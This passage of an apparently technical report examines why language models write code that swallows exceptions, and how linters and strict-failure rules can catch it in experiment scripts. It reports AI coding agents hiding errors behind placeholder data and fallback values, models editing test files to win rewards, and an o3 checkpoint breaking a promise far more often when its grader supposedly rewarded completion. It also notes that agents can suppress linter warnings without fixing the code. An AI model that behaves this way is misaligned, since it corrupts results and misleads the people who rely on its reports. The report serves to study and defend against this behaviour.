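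The paper and the code disagreed in 0% of checks for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5, and between 56% and 84% for the other six agents. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so the judging might have favoured OpenAI's agents. Claude Opus 5.5 served as a second judge on 30 of the papers. It also ranked the OpenAI agents' work as the cleanest, but it passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6.

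## Why language models write over-defensive code

Complaints that language models write over-defensive code are easy to find, but they don't show how often models do it. One count of model-written scripts suggests that models instead handle too few errors.

### How often models handle errors

Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, gave three models the same 150 requests for Python scripts that perform safety calculations for construction sites, such as whether a 15-foot trench needs a protective shield. Only 16% of the 450 scripts contained any error handling. The rate was 23.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 21.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.3% for GPT-4o mini. A language model labeled the scripts, and the grades two software developers gave to 90 of them largely matched its labels.

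These are small models, several generations old, and they wrote each script in one go without running it. Uddin also told them to fill in missing information with realistic values and to write scripts that run without human intervention. If all the inputs are constants in the code, not much can fail, so a human programmer might have left out the handlers too. The study has no human-written scripts for comparison.

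It also treats a crash as a defect. One of its examples of missing error handling is a script that would crash if it received text instead of a number. That crash is the right outcome in an experiment, and arguably in a load calculation. A script that caught every exception and returned a load of 0 would apparently have counted as handling errors.

Uddin's "silent failure rate" of 45.3% is the share of working scripts that got the safety rules wrong, for instance by using a safety factor of 2 where the regulations require 4. Such mistakes raise no exception, so the rate does not measure how often code swallows exceptions.

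DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found agents suppressing errors. The group built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, two of them running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by November 2025 had sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In one pattern, agents write just enough error handling to keep the application running but don't tell the user when something goes wrong. In a journal app, for example, the code logged a failure in the summary feature to the developer console while the user kept seeing "Generating…". In another example, the agent used a placeholder instead of asking for a real API key. When the call failed, the app displayed a stock sentence about having had a good day instead of a summary of the user's entry.

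DAPLab does not say how many failures belong to each pattern. It recorded only failures, so its list can't show how often the same agents handled errors well.

### Missing checks and excess handlers

Models can write too many error handlers and still omit necessary checks. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a finding that 35% of model-written code was less robust than human-written code, and that missing conditional checks caused over 90% of the deficiencies. These figures are second-hand, but they fit DAPLab's observation that agents suppress errors while leaving out clear failure messages and retry logic.

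A conditional check tests a specific assumption, such as whether a list is empty, before the program relies on it. A function can lack such checks and still contain a broad handler:

```python
def mean_score(path):
    try:
        scores = [json.loads(line)["score"] for line in open(path)]
        return sum(scores) / len(scores)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

Suppose the file should contain 500 scores between 1 and 5. If it contains only 480, or if the judge has written 50 instead of 5, Python raises no exception, so the handler doesn't run and the function returns a wrong mean. If the file is missing or empty, the handler does run, and it returns 0.0 when the program should have stopped. The function is both fragile, because it lacks checks, and over-defensive, because its handler is too broad.

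Broad handlers are also easier to write because they require no knowledge of the data. A programmer or model has to know how many scores there should be to check for 500 of them, but a model can add `except Exception` without having seen the file.

Uddin's 16% doesn't contradict the complaints about broad handlers, because it measures whether a script has any error handling, while the complaints are about handlers that catch too much and hide what they caught. A useful comparison between models and human programmers would need to count such handlers in Python programs that both had written for the same tasks. De Pádua and Shang's figures for human code don't provide this comparison because they cover only Java and C#.

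### The training explanation

A popular explanation for the habit is reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on X that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He jokingly asked readers to sign a "welfare petition" for better rewards when exceptions occur, and posted a parody of an agent's function for dividing one number by another. He also said that he did not know what AI companies were doing in reinforcement learning. Goedecke calls the training explanation his "best guess" for why agents write fallbacks. Both are offering a conjecture, which can be set out in four steps:

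1. Reinforcement learning rewards code that finishes and passes automatic checks.
2. If the checks are shallow, swallowing an error raises the expected reward.
3. Training therefore strengthens the habit of swallowing errors.
4. The habit carries over to research code, which often has no tests.

Invented numbers show how swallowing errors could pay. Suppose 30% of a model's programs crash and the other 70% pass the check. The check is shallow, perhaps requiring only that the program exits with code 0 and writes a file with the right columns. If the model wraps its code in broad handlers, 80% of the programs that would have crashed now pass. The expected reward rises from 0.70 to

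0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.94

A check that compares the output with a known answer removes most of the gain, because a default value then passes only when it happens to be correct. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected reward is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.715. Some checks require the program to raise an exception, for example when it receives a negative price, and a broad handler would make the program fail them. In the first example, the handlers would lower the expected reward if they broke more than about a third of the programs that used to pass, since 0.24/0.70 is about 34%.

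The model could also repair the bug. If it repairs half of the crashing programs and uses no handlers, its expected reward is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. If it also adds handlers, 80% of the unrepaired programs pass, and the expected reward rises to 0.97. Under a shallow check, swallowing errors therefore still increases the expected reward, even for a model that is fairly good at fixing them.

Because training reinforces above-average attempts, this advantage can make using handlers a habit. If half of the attempts use handlers, the average reward in the first example is 0.82. Attempts with handlers average 0.12 above that, and those without average 0.12 below. On tasks where nothing can fail, a handler doesn't change the reward, so training does little to discourage it unless the reward penalizes longer programs. This could explain why models guard against very unlikely errors, as Karpathy complains.

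Reinforcement learning can teach models to satisfy a check without doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on coding tasks with unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). The training rewarded any solution the tests accepted, and both models learned to edit the test files. However, the paper doesn't list swallowed exceptions among the ways the models cheated, and Redwood Research deliberately trained them to cheat. Commercial training may use stricter checks.

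One of these models also carried a habit from training into a setting where it served no purpose. When Højmark and colleagues asked it a simple question in a chat without tools, 23 of 96 replies contained no usable answer because the model had tried to consult a repository, the web or some other unavailable source. This makes it more plausible that error handling learned on tested code would carry over to an untested analysis script. In MLR-Bench, Claude Code often used placeholder data after errors, which is consistent with such a carry-over, but the benchmark didn't test where the behaviour came from.

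### Coding style and beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran a larger experiment that is more directly relevant to error handling. They tested whether a model writes what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. They used four checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

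The researchers changed each checkpoint's beliefs by fine-tuning copies of it on invented documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. For one copy, about 4,600 documents described the grader as rewarding defensive code, and an equal number described OpenAI's leadership as wanting code that fails fast. For a second copy, the documents swapped these preferences. No document showed a model acting on the preferences, because the copies might then have simply imitated it.

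Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks. If the copy that believes the grader likes defensive code writes more of it, the model is siding with the grader. The researchers measured the difference as

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

where p₁ is the share of defensive programs when the grader supposedly prefers them and p₀ is the share when the leadership does. Shares of 90% and 50% give a gap of 2.2. Shares of 98% and 90% give a gap of 1.7, although they differ by only 8 percentage points, because this scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

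The documents had to say that the grader and someone else wanted different things, because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, the researchers taught a model only that an invented EU regulation required a certain coding style. The model, which they had previously trained to please OpenAI's leadership, inferred that the leadership wanted that style too.

Error handling was one of three features in the experiment. The defensive option caught specific exceptions and returned a fallback value, while the alternative stopped through an `assert` or an uncaught exception. The other two were list comprehensions versus loops (two ways to build a list) and single versus double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues chose all three as matters of style with no correct answer. That is true of quotation marks, but in a scoring function, returning a fallback value instead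 of crashing can change the result.

The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the three features and 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the first and last checkpoints in all three comparisons, with a posterior probability that rounds to 1.000. The evidence for growth was generally weaker in comparisons without the grader, with probabilities of 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98.

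The trend was less clear on 133 ordinary programming exercises, where the probability that the gap had grown was 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the comparison. On short Python tasks, the probability was at least 0.99 in every comparison with the grader.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, which could explain part of the growth. When the researchers counted only samples in which the model correctly recalled the preferences, the probability of growth was still at least 0.997 in each comparison with the grader. This check used only seven or eight of the 14 task sets, because the earliest checkpoint rarely mentioned the documents on the others.

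Since the o3 trend is an average, it doesn't show how much of the growth came from error handling. Separate results for other models suggest that error handling behaves like the other two features. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the one it was trained to please on all three features. Redwood Research's two test-editing models also favoured the grader by a wider margin on all three features than the models they came from.

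In one example, the version that aimed to please the leadership had learned from the documents that the leadership prefers `try` and `except`. When asked for a function that replaces "bad" with "good" in a list of sentences, which needs only one line of code, it planned a separate `try` block for each layer of the function and a fallback for other errors. No test had rewarded the extra handlers here. In its reasoning, the model justified them by what it thought the leadership wanted.

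The experiment therefore suggests a second way training could produce the habit. In the four-step argument, handlers become more common because they earn rewards, even if the model has no idea of a grader. A model might also write handlers because it expects a grader to like them, even if no grader ever rewarded them. Højmark and colleagues' results for o3 show that coding style follows the model's beliefs about the grader, increasingly so as training proceeds. The results do not show that real graders reward defensive code, because the researchers supplied those beliefs.

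The same method produced a more worrying result when the documents concerned honesty. In one coding task, the agent had to promise never to use a tool that it later needed to finish. The last o3 checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and in 9% when they said the reverse. For the first checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. An agent that expects credit for completion may therefore hide a failure in its report as well as in its code. But the evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and the researchers caution that other runs could differ.

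### Rival explanations

Models could have learned to write broad exception handlers from human code before any reinforcement learning. Their training text includes much production software, where catching every error can be sensible, and tutorials that demonstrate `try` and `except` on toy examples. A model trained on such code might put a web server's error handling into a scoring script. Comparing models' code across programming languages could test this explanation. De Pádua and Shang found far more generic catch blocks in C# than in Java, so a model that mainly imitates people should show a similar difference.

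Training text alone would not easily explain the sevenfold difference between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in Uddin's study, unless the two companies trained their models on very different code. Later training could explain it, but so could differences in the models' size or general ability.

Human raters may also encourage the habit. Many companies train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and a rater who only reads the code may take a handler as a sign of care. A standard method fits a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. If raters choose the version with a handler 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Unlike a reward for passing tests, this bonus applies even when the code inside the handler cannot fail. Some programmers do like the style.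 One reply to Karpathy welcomed Claude Sonnet 4.5's defensive code as an improvement on the swallowed exceptions of earlier models, and another mentioned people who see the habit as an achievement.

A simpler possible explanation is that the user asked for robust code, or that the coding tool's hidden system prompt includes such an instruction. Goedecke mentions the hidden prompt as an alternative to his own explanation, and one reply to Karpathy asked to see the prompt behind the division function. That request was fair because a single example without its prompt shows little about a model's defaults.

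Prompts clearly affect whether models invent missing inputs. Uddin instructed the models to supply realistic values, and the judge found invented values in 78% of the scripts. But prompts probably don't fully explain substituted data, because agents in SciIntegrity-Bench generated substitute data almost as often without the pressure to finish. Neither result covers broad exception handlers, which prompts may affect differently.

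Agents may also add handlers one at a time, each at the line where the traceback shows an error. Suppose an agent runs an evaluation script and gets a `KeyError` because the judge returned `is_harmful` instead of `harmful`. The agent adds a handler that returns `False`. The next run stops with an `IndexError` on an empty response, so the agent adds another. The third run finishes. Each edit is small and removes the latest error message, but the script now counts two kinds of failure as harmless replies. To fix the causes, the agent would have had to read the judge's instructions and find out why the response was empty.

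If this is the main cause, the number of handlers should rise with the number of tracebacks an agent sees in a session, even if the model's training never rewarded swallowed errors. Models that write a script without running it should write fewer handlers. The contrast between Uddin's one-shot scripts and DAPLab's repeatedly revised applications is consistent with this prediction, but the two studies used different models, tasks and measures.

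Several of these causes may act together. A model could learn the syntax from human code, use it more after raters reward it, and respond to each traceback by adding a handler because doing so earned reward during reinforcement learning.

### Comparing checkpoints on the same tasks

The most useful evidence would be the rate of broad handlers at successive checkpoints of one model on the same tasks with the same prompt. The series would have to begin with the base model, which has learned only to predict text, and continue through preference training and reinforcement learning. The explanations predict increases at different points:

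| Main cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Human code | The rate is already high in the base model |
| Human raters | The rate rises during preference training |
| Shallow checks | The rate rises during reinforcement learning, and less if the checks are strict |
| Requests for robustness | The rate is high only with prompts that ask for it |
| Repairs at the traceback | The rate rises with the number of errors in a session |

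Such a comparison would need about 290 scripts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of scripts that swallow errors, at the 5% significance level. The count should exclude other uses of `try` and `except`, because a rise in those might just mean that the model had learned to close files properly.

Højmark and colleagues made part of this comparison when they measured the four o3 checkpoints before fine-tuning them on the invented documents. On 100 short Python tasks, they describe the rate of `try` and `except` as similarly close to the edge of the scale at every checkpoint. Their discussion doesn't specify whether that edge is 0% or 100%. A rate near 100% would mean o3 already had the habit at the first of these checkpoints, while a rate near 0% would mean the training had not produced it on these tasks. Either way, the result doesn't support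 the idea that handlers became much more common during this part of the run.

The result doesn't refute the training explanation either. A rate close to 100% has little room to rise, and the first checkpoint had already gone through some reinforcement learning. Short functions also have few places where swallowing an error would matter. The researchers counted handlers for specific exceptions, but the complaints are mostly about broad handlers.

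A second result fits the training explanation less well. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote almost no `try` and `except` in the task with the broken promise. The version that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning until it edited test files also wrote almost none. Both versions had read the invented documents, but they mentioned them in only about 1% of their reasoning on this task, so the documents probably had little influence. Training on tests it could cheat had evidently not taught the Redwood version to add handlers everywhere. But editing the tests may have earned so much reward that the model had no need to swallow errors.

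A stronger test would continue training two copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks but with different checks. The first copy would be rewarded whenever the program finished and produced a file in the right format. The second would be rewarded only if the values were correct and, on some tasks, only if the program raised an exception when its input was missing. Both copies would then write analysis scripts that have no tests. If the first copy's scripts swallowed more errors, the checks would be the cause, since the training text, prompts and tasks were the same.

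## Linter rules against swallowed exceptions

A team can use a linter to search for swallowed exceptions before it runs an experiment. The linter reads source code and reports lines that match known patterns. It does not execute the program, so it needs no model calls, and it checks handlers that a short trial run would miss because nothing failed.

### How a linter finds a pattern

A linter first parses the file into a syntax tree, a data structure that shows how the parts of a program nest. This is a simplified tree for the body of `is_harmful`, the scoring function that returns `False` after any error:

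```
Try
 ├── body
 │    ├── Assign    verdict = ask_judge(request, reply)
 │    └── Return    json.loads(verdict)["harmful"]
 └── handlers
      └── ExceptHandler
           ├── type    Exception
           └── body
                └── Return    False
```

A linter rule is a condition on the code's syntax tree. For example, the rule in *use_contextlib_suppress.rs*, a source file from an early version of the linter Ruff, matches a `try` statement that has no `else` block and exactly one handler, containing only `pass`. Adding a second handler prevents a match.

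The syntax tree shows that the handler returns `False`, but not that `False` also means "harmless reply", and this double meaning corrupts the metric. A linter can therefore check a handler's form, but not whether the returned value could pass for a result.

Two common linters for Python are Pylint and Ruff, which comes from the company Astral. These are their main rules on exception handling:

| Rule | Flags | Passes | On by default |
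|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff E722 | `except: return 0` | `except Exception: return 0` | Yes |
| Ruff BLE001 | `except Exception: return 0` | the same, after logging the traceback | Since version 0.16 |
| Ruff S110 | `except Exception: pass` | `except Exception: score = 0` | Not before 0.16 |
| Ruff S112 | `except Exception: continue` | `except Exception: score = 0` | Not before 0.16 |
| Ruff SIM105 | `except ValueError: pass` | `with suppress(ValueError):` | Not before 0.16 |
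| Ruff TRY300 | `return score` at the end of a `try` block | `return score` in an `else` block | No |
| Pylint W0702 | `except: return 0` | `except ValueError: return 0` | Yes |
| Pylint W0718 | `except Exception: return 0` | `except ValueError: return 0` | Yes |

Astral raised the number of Ruff's default rules from 59 to 413 in version 0.16, released in July 2026. The defaults in Ruff's preview mode changed again a month later, according to the release notes for 0.16.5. A team that relies on particular rules should therefore select them by name.

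### Broad handlers

E722 covers only the bare `except:`. Astral's documentation for the rule, *bare-except (E722)*, suggests replacing it with `except Exception` and a `print`. This lets Control-C stop the program again but still hides the programmer's own mistakes. The corrected code in Pylint's *bare-except / W0702* is better because it catches only `ImportError`, but it then sets the missing module to `None`, which could silently disable part of an experiment.

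BLE001 flags `except Exception` and `except BaseException`. Since Ruff's *Change BLE001 to correctly parse exception tuples*, it also flags tuples that include `Exception`, such as `except (ValueError, Exception)`. It doesn't flag a bare `except:`, as Kitaev noted in *Fix BLE001 false-positive on raise ... from None*, so a team needs E722 as well.

*Ruff v0.16.0* (Willison, 2026) describes running the new defaults on three of Willison's open-source projects. In one of them, BLE001 flagged a function with the same handler as `is_harmful`, `except Exception` followed by `return False`. The function tests whether a database supports a certain query, so `False` is a valid result there. The warning is still useful because the handler would also hide a misspelt name.

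According to Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*, the rule exempts handlers that raise the exception again and handlers that log its traceback. The second exemption lets this version of the scoring function pass:

```python
def is_harmful(request, reply):
    try:
        verdict = ask_judge(request, reply)
        return json.loads(verdict)["harmful"]
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("Judge failed")
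        return False
```

The metric is exactly as wrong as before. Astral's reason for the exemption is that programmers commonly use logging to pass on a traceback.

The exemption originally covered only the logging methods for errors and more severe events. In version 0.16, Ruff's *Allow more logging methods (BLE001)* extended it to the others, including `logging.debug`, as long as the call includes the traceback. A handler can now satisfy BLE001 by logging a debug message, which Python doesn't display by default.

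Pylint's W0718 (broad-exception-caught) has no exemption for logging, so it flags the function above and is the stricter check for this form of swallowing. Neither linter's rule on broad handlers applies to a narrow handler, whatever it does with the error. *Broad except*, a page that the commercial code checker Klocwork adapted from Pylint's documentation, gives `except ZeroDivisionError: pass` as its example of compliant code.

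### Empty handlers

S110 and S112 come from Bandit, a linter for security problems. OpenStack's *B110* explains that S110 exists because an unusual number of errors may mean somebody is attacking a service, so the program should at least log them. This is sensible for a server whose operators watch the log, but the readers of an experiment mostly look at the results table and may miss a logged error.

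The two rules flag handlers that do nothing and accept handlers that supply a value. Bandit's test cases, in Debian's *try_except_pass.py*, mark a handler as good if it assigns 2 to a variable after an error. They also accept `pass` followed by the same assignment, with the comment "silly, but ok". In a scoring script, supplying a value is often worse than doing nothing, because a handler that sets `score = 0` lets the program continue with an invented score. If the handler only runs `pass`, the score variable may not exist, and the next line that uses it then stops the program.

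The suggested replacement for S112 can do more harm than the original. In a loop over replies, `continue` drops the failed sample. The corrected code in Astral's *try-except-continue (S112)* logs the exception instead and contains no `continue`. If a coding assistant applies this pattern to the judging loop, the result might be:

```python
for reply in replies:
    try:
        verdict = ask_judge(request, reply)
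    except Exception:
        logging.exception("Error occurred")
    verdicts.append(verdict)
```

When the judge fails on the second reply, `verdict` still holds the verdict on the first, and the loop records it twice. The list has the expected length, so checking the number of verdicts doesn't reveal the error. This code passes both S112 and BLE001.

SIM105 recommends a shorter way to ignore an error. Astral's *suppressible-exception (SIM105)* prefers `contextlib.suppress` to `try`, `except` and `pass` because it is more concise and states the programmer's intention. It is just as silent:

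```python
harmful = False
with contextlib.suppress(Exception):
    harmful = json.loads(ask_judge(request, reply))["harmful"]
```

There is no `except` clause here, so E722, BLE001, S110 and S112 have nothing to match. Another style rule, SIM401, recommends replacing certain `if` statements with a dictionary lookup that has a default. Both style rules are reasonable for ordinary software, but a team should probably switch them off for experiment code.

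### The size of the `try` block

The rules whose codes begin with TRY concern the layout of exception handling. The most relevant is TRY300, which recommends moving a final `return` from the `try` block to an `else` block. The same layout would improve the scoring function:

```python
try:
    verdict = ask_judge(request, reply)
except ConnectionError:
    return None
else:
    return json.loads(verdict)["harmful"]
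```

Python runs the `else` block only if the `try` block raised nothing, and the handler doesn't catch exceptions raised in the `else` block. A malformed verdict or a missing field now stops the program, while a dropped connection returns `None`. A change to the documentation for Ruff's *TRY300* explains that the rule exists because a small `try` block avoids catching exceptions that the programmer didn't expect.

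TRY300 doesn't check what the exception handler returns. The "correct" example in its own documentation logged the error and implicitly returned `None` until Ruff's *Fixed documentation for try_consider_else* added a `raise`. Ruff's *Drop a few rules from the preview default set* removed TRY300 from the planned default set, describing it as more pedantic than expected.

### What the rules catch and miss

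The table below shows the results of applying the rules by hand to the forms of swallowing described earlier. It also includes two more Ruff rules, B012 on `finally` blocks and PLW1510 on starting other programs, and their Pylint counterparts.

| Code | Ruff | Pylint |
|---|---|---|
| `except: return False` | E722 | W0702 |
| `except Exception: return False` | BLE001 | W0718 |
| `except Exception: pass` | BLE001, S110 | W0718 |
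| `except Exception: continue` | BLE001, S112 | W0718 |
| Broad handler that returns the error text | BLE001 | W0718 |
| Retry loop with `except Exception` | BLE001 | W0718 |
| Broad handler that logs only the message and returns 0 | BLE001 | W0718 |
| Broad handler that logs the traceback and returns 0 | missed | W0718 |
| `return` in a `finally` block | B012 | W0150 |
| `subprocess.run` without `check` | PLW1510 | W1510 |
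| `except ValueError: return 0.0` | missed | missed |
| `except FileNotFoundError:` followed by sample data | missed | missed |
| `with contextlib.suppress(Exception):` | missed | missed |
| `.get("harmful", False)` | missed | missed |
| `getattr(config, "temprature", 1.0)` | missed | missed |
| `errors="coerce"` followed by `.mean()` | missed | missed |
| `requests[:500]` on a shorter list | missed | missed |
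| Constants written straight into a results file | missed | missed |

Most of the code the linters catch contains a broad handler, so they are well suited to the habit people complain about in model-written code. Both tools would flag `is_harmful`. The forms they miss use a narrow handler or none, and can distort a metric just as much. Finding those forms usually takes a runtime check.

BLE001 also raises false alarms. A handler that catches `Exception` and adds the error to a separate list of failures leaves the scores intact, but the rule flags it unless the handler also logs the traceback. The rule doesn't flag a handler that logs the traceback and returns 0, even though this corrupts the scores.

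Selecting whole groups of rules can backfire. According to Astral's *Rules*, the S group includes S101, which flags every use of `assert`. An agent told to clear all warnings might then delete the sanity checks that protect the experiment.

### A stricter rule for scoring code

A team can write its own rule for the few files where a default value does the most damage. This script prints a warning wherever a handler returns a constant, such as `False`, `0.0` or `None`:

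```python
import ast
import sys

found = False
for path in sys.argv[1:]:
    with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as file:
        tree = ast.parse(file.read())
    for handler in ast.walk(tree):
        if not isinstance(handler, ast.ExceptHandler):
            continue
        for node in ast.walk(handler):
            if isinstance(node, ast.Return) and isinstance(node.value, ast.Constant):
                print(f"{path}:{node.lineno}: handler returns a constant")
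                found = True
sys.exit(1 if found else 0)
```

`ast` is Python's module for syntax trees, and `ast.walk` visits every part of a tree. The outer loop finds the handlers, and the inner loop checks each one for a `return` with a fixed value. If you save the script as `check_handlers.py` and run `python check_handlers.py scoring.py`, it flags `is_harmful` with or without logging. It also flags `except ValueError: return 0.0`, which both linters miss.

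The script misses `return []` because the syntax tree represents an empty list differently from a constant. It also misses `return -1`, which the tree stores as a minus sign applied to 1. A few more lines would cover both. Handlers that set `score = 0` and leave the `return` to later code are harder to catch, because the script would have to follow the variable through the function.

Some of its warnings will be wrong. Take a benchmark whose instructions require a whole number as the answer:

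```python
def is_correct(reply, answer):
    try:
        return int(reply) == answer
    except ValueError:
        return False
```

If the model replies "four", it has failed to follow the instructions, so `False` is the right score. The script also flags `return None`, which is harmless if later code counts the missing verdicts. Since a scoring module usually contains only a few handlers, a person can read each one the script flags and add the acceptable functions to an allowlist.

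### Running the rules before the experiment

This configuration, in a project's `pyproject.toml`, adds the useful rules to Ruff's defaults and switches off the two that encourage silence:

```toml
[tool.ruff]
required-version = "==0.16.5"

[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["E722", "BLE001", "S110", "S112", "B012", "PLW1510"]
ignore = ["SIM105", "SIM401"]
```

According to Astral's *Settings*, the first setting makes Ruff exit with an error if somebody runs a different version. Without a fixed version, Ruff's defaults can change without warning. Willison noticed the 0.16 release because his projects' automatic checks started to fail.

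Software teams usually enforce such rules at two points. A pre-commit hook runs the linter on the changed files when a programmer commits a change. Continuous integration runs it again on a server when the change reaches the shared repository. Ruff can format its warnings so that GitHub or GitLab displays them beside the relevant lines.

Both may come too late for an experiment. An agent can write a script, run it and report the percentage before it commits anything. The team can instead make the run depend on the linter:

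```bash
ruff check . && python check_handlers.py scoring.py && python evaluate.py
```

The shell starts each command only if the previous one exited with code 0, so a warning prevents the evaluation from starting. By default, Ruff checks notebooks as well as ordinary Python files, which is useful because many researchers work in notebooks. It also skips files that the project's version control ignores, which may well include a folder of throwaway experiment scripts.

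### Passing the check without fixing the error

A programmer can tell a linter to ignore a line by adding a comment. In Ruff, `# noqa: BLE001` at the end of a line turns off rule BLE001 for that line. Version 0.16 added `# ruff: ignore[BLE001]`, which can also go on the line above, and `# ruff: file-ignore[BLE001]`, which covers the whole file. A comment may include a reason. The command-line option `--add-ignore` inserts the comments automatically.

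Human programmers use such comments to introduce a rule into an old project. In a proposed change to the Python library Parsons, bmos (2025) added them at nine places that violated BLE001, explaining that the right exception types were unknown and that the rule would still protect new code. osmith did the same for bare handlers in the Osmocom project, so that the linter would pass without changing the logic. These are sensible compromises for code that already works, but an agent that adds the same comment to a scoring function it has just written leaves the result unprotected.

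Reviewers can find the comments by searching a change for `noqa` and `ruff:`. It is harder to notice an agent that changes the handler just enough to pass:

```python
    except (json.JSONDecodeError, KeyError):
        return False
```

This is an improvement because a missing import now stops the run. But the judge's 150 failures on the fine-tuned model's replies came from unfinished JSON, which raises a `JSONDecodeError`, so the script still reports 14.0% instead of 20%. Neither linter flags the new handler, but `check_handlers.py` does.

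An agent with write access could also edit `pyproject.toml` or the custom script, so the copy of the rules that decides whether a run counts should be somewhere the agent can't change it.

Willison had coding agents upgrade three projects, using Codex for sqlite-utils and one other, and Claude Code for the third. On sqlite-utils, Ruff reported 1,618 problems and fixed 1,538 of them automatically. Willison thinks the warnings contain everything an agent needs to fix the problems. That is plausible for a missing time zone, another of the warnings he shows. But an agent can't tell from the warning about a broad handler whether the program should stop, try again or record a missing value, and he doesn't describe what the agents chose.

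To test whether linter feedback makes experiment code safer, researchers could have agents write scoring scripts with and without the feedback, make the judge fail on a known set of replies, and compare how many of those failures each script reports as scores. Counting warnings before and after the feedback would not measure this, because an agent can remove a warning by adding a suppression comment instead of fixing the code.

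## Strict-failure rules for experiment runs

Besides linting code before a run, a team can set rules for what happens when an operation fails during the run. A strict-failure rule requires the run to stop, or mark its result invalid, when something it relies on fails.

### The argument for stopping

The case for strict failure has four premises:

1. An experiment is worth what its result tells us.
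2. A crash tells us nothing false.
3. A swallowed failure may produce a false result.
4. A false result usually costs more than a rerun.

The first premise holds for most evaluations, but less so for training runs, which also produce a model that may be useful even if its evaluation is broken. The third premise follows from arithmetic, since default values turned a true rate of 20% into 14.0%.

A crashed run reports no score, but how the team handles it can still introduce errors. If the team repeats crashed runs until one finishes, and some results make a crash more likely than others, the finished runs are a biased sample. Keeping a list of crashed runs guards against this. A crashed script may also leave a half-written results file that somebody later mistakes for a complete one. Writing the final file only at the end of a run prevents this.

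The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Let R be the loss from a rerun, C the loss from acting on a false result, and p the chance that a swallowed failure leads the team to act on one. Stopping loses less on average if p × C is greater than R. If R is equivalent to 30 hours of work and C to 300, stopping is better on average when p is above 10%.

### A 30-hour run killed by one sample

Suppose an evaluation of 500 samples takes 30 hours. In the last hour, the judge returns one malformed verdict, and the script crashes without having saved anything. If the script had counted that reply as harmless, the metric would have been wrong by at most 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points. The fourth premise fails here because the team loses 30 hours of work to avoid a negligible error.

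A rule that stops a run at the first error also makes long runs unlikely to finish. If each sample has a 0.2% chance of an error, a run of 500 samples finishes with probability 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 37%. A run of 5,000 samples finishes about once in 22,000 attempts.

However, the example justifies keeping the 499 good samples, not inventing a score for the last one. The script could save the 499, record that one sample failed, and continue. Because nobody knows in advance how many samples will fail, the record also helps the team distinguish one failure from 150, whereas a default score would hide the failures in either case.

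Saving completed work changes the cost comparison too. If restarting takes six minutes instead of 30 hours, stopping pays whenever p is above 0.03%.

Some runs can't be repeated, for example because the provider is about to withdraw the model. In that case, the script should keep collecting replies even if the judge is broken, because the team can score saved replies later.

### Servers that ran on invented values

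A more fundamental objection is that programs sometimes do better by continuing with invented values than by crashing. For *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, Rinard and colleagues (2004) changed how several C programs, including the Apache web server and the Sendmail mail server, responded to memory errors. The modified programs discarded any write outside the memory they had reserved and supplied an invented value for any read from there. They continued to serve their users, even after receiving inputs designed to exploit these errors.

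Rinard and colleagues explained that errors in a server usually don't spread far because each request is largely separate. A wrong value may spoil one response but rarely affects the next. In an experiment, all the samples are averaged together, so an invented score always becomes part of the result.

The invented values were small whole numbers, most often 0 and 1, in a sequence meant to let a loop waiting for a particular value eventually end. Values chosen to keep the program running may do little harm in a web server, but in a scoring script, where 0 and 1 are the two possible verdicts, they could be mistaken for real results.

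The first premise also doesn't apply to a server, which is useful as long as it answers requests. The success of failure-oblivious computing is therefore compatible with strict failure in experiments.

### Catching errors one sample at a time

A good compromise is to let errors propagate by default and catch them only at the boundary of a single sample. The handler there names the expected exception types and turns each exception into a failure record, an entry that says which sample failed and why, kept apart from the scores. This is the scoring function from the running example, rewritten to follow the rule:

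```python
class NoReply(Exception):
    """No reply from the judge after all attempts."""

class JudgeFailure(Exception):
    """No usable verdict in the judge's reply."""

def is_harmful(request, reply):
    text = ask_judge(request, reply)
    try:
        verdict = json.loads(text)
    except json.JSONDecodeError as error:
        raise JudgeFailure(f"not valid JSON: {text!r}") from error
    if not isinstance(verdict, dict) or not isinstance(verdict.get("harmful"), bool):
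        raise JudgeFailure(f"no true or false verdict: {text!r}")
    return verdict["harmful"]
```

The function now returns `True` or `False` only if the judge gave that verdict. Otherwise, it raises an exception whose message contains the judge's text. The `get` call is safe here because it returns `None` for a missing field, and the function rejects `None`.

`ask_judge` should raise `NoReply` when its attempts run out. The retry function shown earlier raised `RuntimeError`, which is too general to catch because it also covers GPU memory errors and errors from calling unfinished functions.

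A second function scores all the replies in one condition:

```python
def score_condition(samples, checkpoint, limit):
    scores, failures = {}, {}
    if checkpoint.exists():
        scores, failures = json.loads(checkpoint.read_text())
    for sample in samples:
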